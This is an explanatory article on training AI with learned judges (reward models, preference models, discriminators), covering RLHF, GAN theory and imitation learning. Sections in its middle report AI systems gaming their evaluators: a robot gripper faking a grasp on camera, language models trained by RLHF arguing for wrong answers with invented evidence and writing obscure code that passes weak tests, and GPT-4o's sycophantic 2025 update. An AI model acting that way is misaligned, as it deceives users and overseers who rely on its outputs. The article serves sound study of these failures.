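# Learned judges of quality: training AI on examples of good output instead of a written objective

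## Background: generators, judges and scores

Some machine-learning systems produce work whose quality people can recognise more easily than they can define, such as a summary of a news report, a short story or a repair to a faulty program. To train such a system to do better, developers need a score for each output. One way to get it is a learned judge, a second model that developers train on examples of good work, or on people's choices between outputs, and then use to score the first model's outputs. The best-known case is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which OpenAI used to train ChatGPT. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, presents it as a method for problems that are hard to specify. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes learned preference models as replacing hand-written reward functions, which turn each output into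 a score.

The parts are easiest to see in a single task, which here is to summarise an invented news article in one sentence. In the article, a town council voted on Tuesday night to close Mill Bridge for six months from the start of March because engineers had found cracks in its supports.

The model that writes the summaries is the generator (papers on reinforcement learning call it the policy). Here it is a language model, which writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software draws one of them. Multiplying the probabilities of the drawn tokens gives the probability of the whole summary. The generator therefore defines a probability distribution over all the summaries it could produce for the article, and two runs will often give different summaries. Training changes the model's parameters,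 the millions or billions of numbers inside it, to make some summaries more probable and others less, based on their scores.

### Two ways to get a score

A written objective is a standard stated in advance, as a formula, a test, a rule or a list of criteria. For summaries, the usual formula measures overlap with a reference summary written by a person, and the common family of such measures is called ROUGE. Suppose an editor writes this twelve-word reference for the bridge story: "The council will close Mill Bridge for six months to repair cracks." The simplest overlap score is the fraction of these words that appear in the generator's summary. "The council will close Mill Bridge in March to repair cracks" contains nine of the twelve, so it scores 0.75.

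The alternative is to fit a judge, which for this task takes the article and a candidate summary and returns a single score. Developers commonly build the judge from a language model by adding a final layer that outputs the score. The scores are meaningless at first, and training adjusts the judge's parameters until the scores agree with evidence about which summaries are good.

That evidence comes in two main forms. The first is reference summaries, which developers take to be good. They collect these along with other summaries for contrast and train the judge to tell the two groups apart. The lecture slides of Stanford's *Learning Rewards* show the same method with a robot that has to put a pencil case behind a notebook. A classifier learns from examples of success and failure, and its output becomes the robot's score. When the contrasting examples are the generator's own outputs, the judge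 is called a discriminator. The second form is people's choices between two summaries of the same article. A judge that learns to predict which summary people will pick is called a preference model. Either kind of judge, once trained, can score summaries of new articles without an editor's reference for each one. The learned reward in *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries* (2019) needs only the document and the summary.

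Word-overlap scores don't measure meaning. "Cracks have forced councillors to shut Mill Bridge until September" is accurate, but it shares only four words with the editor's reference and scores 0.33. "The council will not close Mill Bridge for six months to repair cracks" reverses the news, but it contains all twelve of the reference's words and scores a perfect 1.0. A stricter version of the formula counts pairs of adjacent words, and the false sentence still matches ten of the eleven pairs. Anyone can see why by reading the formula. A learned judge may well give the false sentence a low score, but it contains no written standard, so a developer has to infer what it rewards by trying it on many summaries. Its training data is also limited. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, note that their judge was trained on a small amount of comparison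 data covering a fairly narrow range of summaries. Its scores for summaries outside that range are extrapolations.

### Copying, selecting and reinforcing

The most direct use of good summaries involves no judge at all. In supervised fine-tuning, developers gather articles with summaries they regard as good, and they adjust the generator so that it gives a higher probability to each token of those summaries, given the article and the tokens before it. The quantity that training pushes down is

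loss = −Σ log p(next token in the example),

which would reach zero only if the generator were certain of every token in every example. The generator writes nothing of its own during this process; it learns to copy. Developers often begin this way and bring in a score afterwards, as Stiennon and colleagues did with a summariser for posts on the website Reddit.

Best-of-n selection uses a score but leaves the generator unchanged. The generator produces n outputs, the judge scores them, and the software keeps the highest-scoring one. In Lambert's example, four outputs for one prompt (the text the generator responds to) score 0.7, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, so the software keeps the first and discards the rest. At that setting, the generator has to write four summaries of every new article to deliver one. Developers who want the effect to last can run supervised fine-tuning on the selected outputs, which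 is called rejection sampling.

Reinforcement learning from a score changes the generator itself, and it does so by means of the generator's own outputs. A round of training runs roughly as follows:

1. The generator writes one or more summaries of an article.
2. The judge gives each summary a score.
3. The training algorithm compares each score with a baseline, an estimate of what the generator typically achieves on that article.
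4. The algorithm adjusts the parameters so that summaries above the baseline become more probable and summaries below it less probable.

The next round uses new articles and the slightly altered generator, and a training run may contain thousands of rounds or more.

The four scores from the best-of-n example show what the comparison does. One of the algorithms that Lambert describes takes as the baseline for each output the average score of the others. The first output scored 0.7 and the other three averaged 0.33, which leaves a difference of +0.37. For the remaining outputs the differences are −0.17, +0.10 and −0.30. The technical name for such a difference is the advantage, and it enters the update like this:

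change in parameters ∝ advantage × ∇ log p(output).

The symbol ∇ log p(output) is the direction to move the parameters to make that output more likely. A positive advantage moves them in that direction, a negative one moves them in the opposite direction, and the size of the advantage determines the size of the step. All four summaries therefore affect the update, whereas best-of-n keeps only one.

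Reinforcement learning trains the generator with a score instead of the correct summary that supervised fine-tuning supplies token by token. In the set-up of Stiennon and colleagues, the generator receives one score for the whole summary. The algorithm doesn't depend on how the score is produced, so it would also run with a word-overlap measure in place of a learned judge.

### How far the generator has moved

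After many rounds the generator may write very differently from the model that went in. The standard measure of the change is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. Let P(y) be the probability that the trained generator gives to an output y, and Q(y) the probability that the starting generator gave to the same output. Then

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(y) × log [P(y) / Q(y)],

where the sum runs over all possible outputs. The result is zero if the two generators give every output the same probability, and it grows as they diverge.

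Suppose, for example, that only two summaries of the bridge story are possible and that the starting generator produces each half the time. If training raises the first to 90% and lowers the second to 10%, the KL divergence is about 0.37 (with natural logarithms). If the first had started at 1% instead, the same final percentages would give a divergence of about 3.8, roughly ten times as large. The divergence is high when training makes rare outputs common.

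Real generators can produce too many summaries for developers to compute the full sum, so they estimate it by sampling outputs from the trained generator and averaging log [P(y) / Q(y)] over them. People in the field often call this quantity "KL distance", though Lambert notes that it is not a true distance. One reason is that swapping P and Q generally changes the answer. It also doesn't measure improvement, because a generator can drift by the same amount towards better summaries or worse ones.

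Developers also use the quantity as a brake. Stiennon and colleagues trained their summariser on a combined reward,

R = judge's score − β × log [P(y) / Q(y)],

so that an output lost points to the extent that the trained generator had made it more likely than the starting one did. The number β sets the exchange rate: a large β holds the generator near its starting point, and a small β lets it go further in pursuit of the score. They give two purposes for the penalty. It discourages the generator from collapsing onto a single way of writing, and it keeps the outputs similar to those on which the judge was trained.

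### The quality wanted, the labels and the judge

A proxy is a measurable score that people use in place of the quality they want. Some tasks, such as playing a computer game for a high score, hardly need one, because the game displays the exact number the player wants. According to the Stanford slides, robotics, dialogue and driving come with no such number, and developers often use a proxy. Summarising has no built-in score either, and both word overlap and the output of a learned judge are proxies for the quality of a summary.

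A word-overlap formula can differ from the quality it is meant to measure. With a learned judge, the labels it is trained on can differ from the quality, and its scores can differ from the labels. People easily confuse the quality, the labels and the scores, partly because they use the word "preference" for all three.

The desired quality is whatever the people in charge of the task care about. For Stiennon and colleagues, it was how faithfully a summary conveys the original post to someone who can read only the summary. No instrument can measure this directly, because it depends on what readers understand.

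Each label records a verdict on particular outputs, for example that one summary is better than another or that a summary belongs among the good examples. A person or another model can supply the label. It does not record the reasons for the verdict, how close the decision was, or how carefully the labeler read. The verdict can also differ from the one the people in charge would have given. Stiennon and colleagues could not make enough comparisons themselves, so they hired and trained labelers and checked their work. On a sample of comparisons, the labelers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time. The researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time, so there was not always a single expert verdict for the labels to match.

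The judge is a function fitted to the labels. During the generator's training, nearly all the outputs it scores are ones that nobody has labeled. Stiennon and colleagues released a dataset of 64,832 comparisons, which is a lot of human labeling but covers only a tiny fraction of the summaries a generator can write. For unlabeled outputs, the judge's scores depend on whatever pattern it learned from the labeled ones.

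Whether more labels will repair a judge depends on where its fault lies. Suppose hurried labelers tend to pick the longer of two summaries of the bridge story, whether or not the extra words add anything. A judge that gives high scores to padding has then fitted its labels correctly, but the labels don't match the quality wanted. A few thousand more comparisons from the same labelers would only strengthen its preference for length. Now suppose the labelers read with care, but hardly any of the summaries they compared got the council's decision backwards. A judge that gives a high score to "The council will not close Mill Bridge" has failed to learn what the labelers would prefer. A few thousand more comparisons, including some with reversed summaries, might well repair it.

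## The argument that quality can be left undefined

Most engineering begins with a statement of what would count as success. Developers who train a judge on examples or choices leave that statement out, and the case for doing so has four premises:

1. People recognise good outputs that they cannot define.
2. Examples of good outputs, or people's choices between outputs, carry the standard that people apply.
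3. A learner trained on those examples or choices recovers that standard, and not another one that fits them equally well.
4. The recovered standard still tracks quality once a generator is optimised against it.

If all four hold, a developer can train a generator to write good summaries without anyone ever saying what a good summary is.

Each premise can fail while the other three hold. Premise 1 fails if readers in a hurry approve a fluent summary of the bridge story that gives the wrong month. Premise 2 fails if an editor with perfect judgement supplies examples only about council meetings, which show little about how to summarise a murder trial. Premise 3 fails if her good examples are all short and the contrasting ones all long, because a judge that only counts words will fit them perfectly. Premise 4 fails if a judge that ranks ordinary summaries exactly as she would gives its highest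 score to some strange text it was never shown, which a generator could then produce during training.

People often treat evidence for one premise as evidence for all of them. An experiment in which readers reliably pick the better of two summaries supports only premise 1. A judge's agreement with labels held back from its training supports premises 2 and 3, at least for outputs like the labeled ones. Premise 4 remains untested until someone trains a generator against the judge.

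### Recognition without definition

Philosophical arguments for premise 1 usually start with Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher of science. He opened *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) with the claim that "we can know more than we can tell". For example, we can pick out the face of a person we know among a million others, but usually can't say how. He called this tacit knowing. The philosophy blog post *tacit knowledge* (2020) points out that Polanyi admitted it is hard to say exactly what the claim means, and that much depends on how one understands "tell".

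The argument for learned judges depends only on the claim that people can't write down their standard of quality in a form a program could use. The stronger claim, that no formula could capture what people recognise, would rule out learned judges too, because a trained judge is itself a formula with millions of numbers in it.

The philosopher Sibley (1959) supports Premise 1 in more detail in *Aesthetic Concepts*, which discusses words such as "graceful", "delicate" and "balanced". A shape is square if it has four equal sides and four right angles. "Intelligent" has no such definition, but certain facts, such as being good at chess, can count only in favour of it, and enough of them settle the matter. Sibley argued that "delicate" lacks even these loose conditions. Someone who hears a full description of a vase as thin, pale and gently curved can still wonder whether it is delicate, because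 the same description would suit an insipid vase. A colour that makes one painting delicate may spoil another. Sibley did allow that conditions can rule a word out (a painting done entirely in pale pastels can't be garish), but he thought none could guarantee that it applies. He held that people learn these words from examples rather than rules.

Sibley went on to deny that anyone can extract from the examples a set of principles that will decide new cases, so his last point supports training on examples less than it seems to. He imagined a man with no taste who hides the fact by carefully observing which objects people call delicate and working out some generalisations. The man often says the right thing, but a slight change in an object might ruin his calculations without warning, since he "has not seen, but guessed". A learned judge is in a similar position, because it receives pixels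 or words and fits regularities to other people's verdicts. A developer needs it only to agree with people often enough to be useful, and it can hold far more regularities than a man can, but Sibley thought the obstacle was not complexity. If he was right, his paper supports premise 1 and counts against premise 3, so it is a poor authority for the argument as a whole.

### A backflip from 900 comparisons

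*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) describes the experiment that did most to bring premise 1 into modern machine learning. The researchers wanted a method for tasks in which people can recognise the right behaviour but not necessarily demonstrate it, such as a backflip by a simulated one-legged robot. The robot began by moving at random. From time to time the software showed a person two clips of its movements, each one or two seconds long, and the person picked the one that came closer to a backflip. A judge learned to predict these choices, and reinforcement learning trained the robot to raise the judge's score. The robot's new movements then supplied new clips for people to compare.

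The judge gives a score to each moment of a clip. If S(A) and S(B) are the total scores of two clips, the predicted probability that the person prefers A is

P(A preferred to B) = exp S(A) / [exp S(A) + exp S(B)].

If two clips have equal total scores, each has a predicted 50% chance of being chosen. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring clip's chance to 73%, and a three-point lead raises it to 95%. Training adjusts the judge until these probabilities fit the recorded choices as closely as possible. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that the person answers at random 10% of the time, because people make some mistakes even when the better clip is obvious.

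The backflip took 900 comparisons and less than an hour of human time. DeepMind (2017), which worked on the project with OpenAI, also reports around 900. The researchers made the comparisons themselves and knew what they were looking for. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) reports that the robot meanwhile accumulated about 70 hours of simulated experience, so people saw only a very small part of what it did.

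OpenAI described the backflip as "simple to judge but challenging to specify". Its staff spent two hours writing a reward formula that multiplied the robot's backward rotation by a factor that depended mostly on its height. The robot trained on this formula also did backflips, though OpenAI thought them much less elegant. For this task, the evidence therefore supports a modest version of premise 1, in which a definition exists but takes longer to write and gives a worse result. The judgment that it was worse rests on the researchers' own view of two animations.

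Christiano and colleagues learned more about premises 2 and 3 from tasks that already had a score, because they could check what the judge had recovered. They hid the score from the learner and gave it comparisons instead. On eight simulated robotics tasks, a learner given 700 human comparisons performed nearly as well as one trained on the real score. Results were more mixed on seven Atari games, with 5,500 comparisons each. In Q*bert, the learner never beat the first level from human feedback, perhaps because short clips of that game are hard to follow.

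Whether a judge recovers the standard also depends on how developers build the judge. In *Preference Transformer* (2023), 300 human answers were enough to train the same simulated robot to do a double backflip when the judge could take earlier moments into account. Although people could see the double backflip in either case, the robot failed to learn it with a judge that scored each moment separately, because a single moment does not show how many times the robot has already turned.

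Premise 4 also failed in the 2017 experiments. In one test, Christiano and colleagues trained the judge only on comparisons from the start of training. In the game Pong, the player sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, and it kept up endless rallies. The labels in this test came from the game's own score, so human error did not cause the failure. The judge had learned only part of the standard, and training pushed the player into behaviour where the missing part mattered.

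### Five hundred pictures in place of a definition

In June 2025, Liu, Zhan and colleagues applied the argument to image generators in *Fake it till You Make it*. They say their method, GAN-RM, needs neither human preference labels nor an explicit list of the dimensions of quality. The only outside data it uses is a small set of images that the user considers good.

For image quality, half of the training data was 500 target images from JourneyDB, a public image dataset, and the other half was ordinary output from the generator. The images are unpaired, so a target image and an ordinary one needn't come from the same prompt. The judge is a discriminator made of two networks. CLIP, an existing network, turns an image into a list of numerical features, and a small added network converts these features into a score between 0 and 1 for how likely the image is to be a target.

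Five hundred images is very little data, so Liu and colleagues used the judge to enlarge its own training set. They had it score a new batch of the generator's outputs, then added the highest-scoring ones to the good examples, with smaller label values for those ranked lower, and added low-scoring ones to the ordinary examples. They then retrained the judge on the larger set.

They used the finished judge in three ways. The simplest was best-of-n selection, which kept the highest-scoring of ten images for each prompt. They also fine-tuned the generator on the top image for each prompt. The third way was to pair the highest-scoring image with the lowest-scoring one and apply direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a generator to make the preferred output in each pair more likely relative to the rejected one. DPO normally relies on human choices, but here all 20,000 choices came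 from the judge's scores. They ran the process for three rounds, training a new judge for each.

The table gives the DPO results for two open-source image generators, Stable Diffusion 1.5 and its larger successor SDXL. It compares them with results from DiffusionDPO, an earlier method that used a million human preference labels. FID measures how far the generated images' overall statistics are from those of a reference collection, so lower is better. ImageReward and PickScore are learned preference models, and higher scores from them are better.

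| Generator and measure | Untrained | DiffusionDPO (1 million human labels) | GAN-RM (500 target images) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, FID | 72.06 | 68.15 | 63.61 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, ImageReward | −0.040 | 0.180 | 0.240 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, PickScore | 19.460 | 19.869 | 20.032 |
| SDXL, FID | 62.83 | 63.24 | 61.95 |
| SDXL, ImageReward | 0.790 | 1.033 | 0.893 |
| SDXL, PickScore | 21.235 | 21.628 | 21.305 |

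On Stable Diffusion 1.5, the smaller generator, GAN-RM did better than DiffusionDPO, which used two thousand times as much data. On SDXL, it achieved less than half of DiffusionDPO's gain on ImageReward and under a fifth of its gain on PickScore. GAN-RM's lead on FID is also less impressive than it looks, because Liu and colleagues computed FID against JourneyDB, the source of the target images. A judge trained to pick out JourneyDB images should make the generator's output more like JourneyDB, whether or not that makes the images better. The most direct evidence is a comparison by 14 volunteers of images for 50 prompts. They preferred the trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 to the original 74.4% of the time, but did not compare it with DiffusionDPO.

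These results mostly test premise 2, and they support it. Five hundred example pictures were enough to produce an improvement that strangers noticed. The results don't test premise 1, because nobody in the study tried to define a good image and failed. The method needs no list of criteria, but somebody still had to choose JourneyDB as a source of good images, and that choice specifies quality by example. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a poor set of target images may produce a poor judge.

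Premise 3 has partial support. The judge could have used any difference between JourneyDB images and Stable Diffusion's, including differences nobody cares about, but the volunteers' verdict suggests that much of what it learned overlapped with what people like. A second experiment, in which the judge learned from 15,690 safe images, is less reassuring. A measure of inappropriate content in Stable Diffusion 1.5's output fell from 42 to 18, but the match between image and prompt also fell, from 0.698 to 0.591, and FID worsened from 110 to 118. Some loss of match is harmless if the prompt asked for something unsafe and the generator left it out. The worse FID is harder to explain that way and may mean the judge was rewarding something besides safety.

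As for premise 4, the training put only light pressure on the judge. FID for Stable Diffusion 1.5 improved in each of the three rounds, though by less after the first, and Liu and colleagues stopped there. They report no run that continued until the judge's score diverged from people's preferences, so we don't know at what point this judge would stop being a good guide.

### When people approve of bad work

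Premise 1, which has so far looked like the safest of the four, assumes that the people who supply the labels can tell good work from bad. The 2017 project had already produced a counterexample. OpenAI described a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object but instead learned to place its gripper between the camera and the object, which looked like a grasp on the evaluators' screens. The evaluators could easily have defined grasping, but they couldn't tell from a flat image whether the robot was doing it.

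A larger study looked for the same problem in language models. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) used two tasks with known right answers so they could compare what people approved with what was correct. In the first, a model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. Evaluators had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the second, a model wrote a program, and computer science and engineering students had ten minutes to decide whether it worked. They could run the program and write their own tests.

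For the question-answering task, Wen and colleagues trained the model twice, each time against a different learned judge of human approval. One judge was built from evaluations of similar arguments and the other from general chatbot preferences. They had too few human evaluations of programs to train a judge, so they rewarded the programming model for passing the two simplest available tests, which resembled the checks that evaluators wrote for themselves.

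After training, approval rose by 6.0 and 9.4 percentage points in the two question-answering runs and by 14.3 points in programming, but correctness barely improved. The evaluators also became worse at spotting errors. In the run whose judge was built from similar arguments, they accepted 41.0% of the original model's wrong answers and 65.1% of the trained model's. The share of wrong programs they accepted rose from 29.6% to 47.9%. The students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the original's and wrote slightly more tests, so they weren't putting in less effort.

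Wen and colleagues also read the outputs to see what had changed. The original model sometimes switched from defending one answer to defending the other, which exposed its errors. The trained model argued consistently for the wrong answer and invented more believable evidence. Its programs became harder to read, so the student evaluators relied on their own simple tests, which the faulty programs passed. One such program passed every test its evaluator had written but only 26.8% of the dataset's full tests, compared with 58.3% for the original model's attempt at the same problem.

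The experiment casts doubt on premises 1 and 4. Before training, evaluators of the question-answering model were already wrong more than 40% of the time, when random guessing would have been wrong 50% of the time. This counts against premise 1, because people given three minutes could hardly recognise a correct answer about a long passage. The error rate rose after training, which counts against premise 4, because the optimisation made people's verdicts less reliable. The models were small by current standards, with about seven billion parameters, and both tasks have definite answers. Nobody knows what the error rates would be for stories or summaries, which have no answer key to reveal the evaluators' mistakes.

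The same problem reached ChatGPT's many users in April 2025. OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT, on the 24th and 25th, and began withdrawing the update on the 28th. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the model had become noticeably sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. Among other changes, OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Its early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check, but it didn't isolate the effect of the ratings.

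Before the release, OpenAI's automated evaluations looked good and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it, but some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, quoted the company's first statement, in which it admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". A user who presses thumbs-up records how an answer felt at the time, and may judge it differently a week later.

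The episode offers evidence both for and against premise 1. Ordinary users, whose approval had become part of the reward, preferred worse behaviour. But the testers who were right sensed a fault they could not yet put into words, which is the kind of knowledge Polanyi described. Sibley had observed that only a minority have refined and wide-ranging taste, and "people recognise good outputs" does not specify which people. OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, also already explicitly discouraged sycophancy. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) he was concerned that the company had deployed a model whose goals were so clearly different from the ones it wanted.

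### Better-informed evaluators

None of these cases proves that people cannot recognise good work. The gripper's evaluators could not judge depth, and the readers in the study by Wen and colleagues lacked time. One reply is that if developers gave evaluators what they were missing, the evaluators' approval would again match the quality of the work.

OpenAI reported that it solved the gripper problem by adding thick white lines to the image so that evaluators could judge depth. A result from Wen and colleagues also supports the reply. When they trained their models on actual correctness instead of approval, the models got better at the tasks, and their remaining errors misled people far less often. More accurate labels should therefore reduce the harm, if people can produce them.

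Giving evaluators more time may not be enough to produce reliable judgments. The judge behind the rise from 41.0% to 65.1% was trained on judgments from an earlier study, in which evaluators had no time limit and were told to do their best. The model trained against that judge still became much better at misleading people who had three minutes. Wen and colleagues did not test whether it would also mislead people who had much more time.

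Another proposal is to have a second model help the evaluator, for example by criticising the output, writing test cases or arguing the other side. Wen and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that researchers had seldom tested such help on subtle, misleading errors. A helper trained to win the evaluator's approval could also mislead the evaluator. In the question-answering task, the model had already given evaluators a kind of help, an argument for its answer, and that argument misled them.

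The GPT-4o episode in 2025 is some evidence that better-informed people notice more problems. OpenAI describes its expert testers as experienced model designers who have absorbed the Model Spec, and some of them sensed a problem that the user trials had missed. The evidence is thin, because OpenAI doesn't report how many testers objected or how often testers have had the same feeling about updates that turned out to be fine. OpenAI released the update despite their concerns, but it has since committed to blocking launches based on such impressions, even when user trials look good, and to adding specific tests for sycophancy.

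Those remedies narrow the gap partly by putting part of the standard into words, which helps people recognise good work. The white lines helped because the researchers had worked out that the evaluators were misjudging depth. Someone has to define sycophancy before anyone can test for it, and the expert testers had learned their job from a written document.

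## What a discriminator's score means

According to Premise 2, examples of good work contain the standard people apply. One way to test this is to work out what score a discriminator would give if it were trained perfectly, with unlimited examples and a network flexible enough to fit any pattern in them. If that ideal score doesn't reflect the standard, more data and bigger networks won't fix that.

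When a developer trains a discriminator to tell an editor's summaries from a generator's, each label records only which of the two wrote the summary. The editor's best summary gets the same label as one she rushed.

### The best possible discriminator

Discriminators became widely known through generative adversarial networks (GANs), which Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014) introduced in *Generative Adversarial Nets* and tried out on small images such as handwritten digits and faces. They compared the generator to a team of counterfeiters and the discriminator to the police. The discriminator D receives an item x, which is either a reference or an output of the generator, and returns its estimate of the probability that x is a reference. Both networks train on the same quantity:

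V = average of log D(x) over the references + average of log(1 − D(x)) over the generator's outputs.

Training adjusts the discriminator to raise V and the generator to lower it. V would reach its maximum of zero if the discriminator gave every reference a 1 and every generated item a 0. That is possible only if the generator never produces an item that also occurs among the references. For an item that occurs in both groups, the score that maximizes V is between 0 and 1.

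To find the best compromise, let p(x) be the frequency of x among the references and q(x) its frequency in the generator's output. (These are not the P and Q of the KL formula.) The item x contributes this much to V:

p(x) log D(x) + q(x) log(1 − D(x)).

A fully flexible discriminator can choose D(x) separately for every x, so we can maximise the expression one item at a time. Its slope with respect to D(x) is p(x)/D(x) − q(x)/(1 − D(x)). The slope is positive for small values of D(x), negative for large ones, and zero at

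D*(x) = p(x) / [p(x) + q(x)].

The formula assumes that the discriminator sees equal numbers of references and generated items. Counting gives the same answer. Suppose the discriminator sees 10,000 reference summaries, of which 500 are excellent, and 10,000 generated ones, of which 100 are. Of the 600 excellent summaries, 500 are references, so its best estimate of the probability that an excellent summary is a reference is 500/600, or about 0.83. Researchers still rely on this result. *Distribution Matching Distillation for Continuous Diffusion Language Models* (2026), for example, repeats the derivation for a type of model that produces text by gradually removing noise.

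### Why fooling it means matching the references

A score above 1/2 means x is more common among the references than in the generator's output. If training rewards high scores, the generator will produce x more often. As q(x) rises, the score for x falls once the discriminator adjusts. Outputs that the generator overproduces score below 1/2 and become rarer. Training stops favoring some outputs over others only when q equals p for every possible output.

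Goodfellow and colleagues proved that against the best discriminator,

V = −log 4 + 2 × JSD(p, q).

JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is the average of the KL divergences of p and q from their midpoint, the distribution (p + q)/2. It is zero only when p and q are identical, so the generator can reach the lowest possible V only by reproducing the references' distribution exactly.

The proof that training converges assumes unlimited capacity, a discriminator that reaches its optimum at every step, and a generator whose output frequencies can be adjusted directly. Real training alternates between adjusting the parameters of two networks with limited capacity. *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017), a later introduction to GANs, states that the convergence results don't apply in that case. But the mathematics does establish which direction the score pushes the generator, which is enough to test premise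 2.

Suppose an editor grades summaries as plain, good or excellent but never shows her grades to the discriminator. The table gives the discriminator's ideal scores against each of two generators.

| Grade | Share of references | Share from early generator | Score | Share from later generator | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 70% | 80% | 0.47 | 50% | 0.58 |
| Good | 25% | 19% | 0.57 | 30% | 0.45 |
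| Excellent | 5% | 1% | 0.83 | 20% | 0.20 |

Against the early generator, the scores rank the grades in the same order as the editor does. A developer who checked the judge at this stage would probably conclude that it had learned to recognise quality. Against the later generator, the order is reversed. Excellent summaries are as good as before, but they score lowest because the generator now writes them four times as often as the editor does. The score measures how often the editor writes a given grade of summary relative to the generator. It matched quality at first only because the early generator wrote few good summaries.

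The Jensen-Shannon divergence from the references follows the same pattern, at about 0.011 for the early generator and 0.034 for the later one. By this measure, which adversarial training reduces, the later generator is about three times as far from its target, although any reader would prefer its summaries.

A generator can overshoot like this if the judge stays fixed while it trains. Under the combined reward that Stiennon and colleagues used, where β sets the strength of the KL penalty, the optimal distribution multiplies each output's starting probability by exp(score/β) and rescales the results to add up to 1. *The Reward Was in Your Data All Along* (2026) points out that this optimum matches the references exactly when β is 1 and the score is the logarithm of p/q, with q taken from the starting generator. A developer can estimate that score from a discriminator, because D*/(1 − D*)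 equals p/q. For the early generator, p/q is 5 for excellent summaries, so with β at 1 their share rises from 1% to 5%, and the other grades end up at 70% and 25%. Halving β squares the ratios, which raises the share of excellent summaries to roughly 21% and puts the other grades at 51% and 28%, almost exactly like the later generator. A discriminator retrained at that point would push the share of excellent summaries back down.

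### Copied faults and penalised improvements

The formula treats an editor's faults like anything else she does. Suppose 10% of her summaries give the wrong month, but only 2% of a careful generator's do. The ideal score is 0.10/0.12, or 0.83, for a summary with the wrong month and 0.90/1.88, or 0.48, for one with the right month, so training will teach the generator to make the mistake more often.

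An improvement that never occurs among the references scores even lower. If the generator learned to mention a cost that the editor always overlooks, p(x) and the score would both be zero for those summaries. For outputs that neither the editor nor the generator has ever produced, the formula gives 0/0. Goodfellow and colleagues note in their proof that the discriminator doesn't need to be defined there, so any score that a trained network gives such an output is an extrapolation.

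These problems are mild when the references are much better than the generator's output, because moving towards the references then improves the output, as it did for GAN-RM. Some of a person's standard also enters through their choice of references. If the editor threw away her plain summaries before training, 83% of the rest would be good and 17% excellent, and plain work would get an ideal score of zero. Premise 2 therefore holds for discriminators in a limited form, since the references reflect the standard someone used to select them, but not how that person would rank them against each other.

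Matching how often a feature appears in the good examples can also be better than maximising merit. A striking first sentence may improve one summary but become tiresome when every summary has one. A judge that scores each summary on merit alone will keep rewarding such openings, whereas a discriminator will score them lower once the generator uses them more often than the examples do.

Wiliński, Leqi and Nagpal (2026) provide some evidence on this in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*. Their references were 4,000 answers that GPT-5.1 had written for adults or children. The discriminator scored each answer from eight features: ratings of helpfulness and harmlessness from another language model, five measures of topic, and length. They fine-tuned a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, on the references. A prompted language model rated its answers better than the original model's in 79.0%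 of the comparisons that produced a winner. Further training against the discriminator raised this to 85.8%. Training instead to maximise the average of the helpfulness and harmlessness ratings lowered it from 79.0% to 73.8%.

The advantage did not carry over to a second model, Gemma 3, where maximising the ratings reached 75.9% and the discriminator reached 61.8%. So matching the references is sometimes the safer target, but these experiments don't show that it usually is.

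### A score that fades as the generator improves

If the generator ever matched the references, p(x) and q(x) would be equal and the ideal score would be 1/2 for every output. Plain, good and excellent summaries would all get the same score, so a developer who saved the discriminator at the end of a perfect training run could not use it later to tell better outputs from worse ones.

Real training stops well short of this point, but the signal still weakens. Wiliński and colleagues tracked the chance that their discriminator scored a randomly chosen reference above a randomly chosen generator output. Guessing would give 0.5. When they trained Qwen2.5-3B without the fine-tuning step, the figure fell from 0.831 to 0.684.

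A discriminator that separates the two groups well may still be poor at choosing between outputs of the same generator. In another test, Wiliński and colleagues fitted discriminators to tell the GPT-5.1 references from answers by a different model, GPT-OSS-20B. The same chance was 0.833 for answers to adults and 0.910 for answers to children. When they used these discriminators for best-of-n selection with n = 16, the selected answer beat a randomly chosen one in only 58.2% of the comparisons that produced a winner. Wiliński and colleagues suggest that the sixteen candidates were often too similar for selection to help much. The discriminators had also never been trained to compare one GPT-OSS-20B answer with another, as best-of-n selection requires.

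### Scores for actions

Some of the theory behind discriminators as rewards comes from robot control, where the references are recordings of an expert performing a task. The simplest way to use these recordings is behavioural cloning, which trains the learner to predict the expert's action in each recorded situation, much as supervised fine-tuning trains a language model to predict the next token. A small error can take the learner into a situation the expert never faced, where it is likely to make a bigger error.

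Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, applied the GAN idea to this problem. Their method, known as GAIL, defines p and q over pairs of a situation and an action, so the discriminator estimates whether the expert or the learner took this action in this situation. In each round the learner tries the task, the discriminator takes a training step on the learner's attempts and the expert's recordings, and reinforcement learning makes actions that look like the expert's more probable. A limit on the KL divergence between successive versions of the learner keeps each update small. (Ho and Ermon label the learner's actions 1 and the expert's 0, so in their formulas log D is a cost to reduce. Most of the later papers discussed here use the opposite labels.)

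Because the reward covers situations as well as actions, the learner is also rewarded for getting back to where the expert would have been. Ho and Ermon tested GAIL on nine simulated control tasks, scoring random behaviour as 0 and the expert as 1. GAIL almost always scored at least 0.7. On the hardest task, controlling a humanoid body, it matched the expert with every amount of data tested, while behavioural cloning never scored above 0.6. Behavioural cloning needed less data on one task, reaching for a target. GAIL needed about as much practice in the simulator as training the expert had taken.

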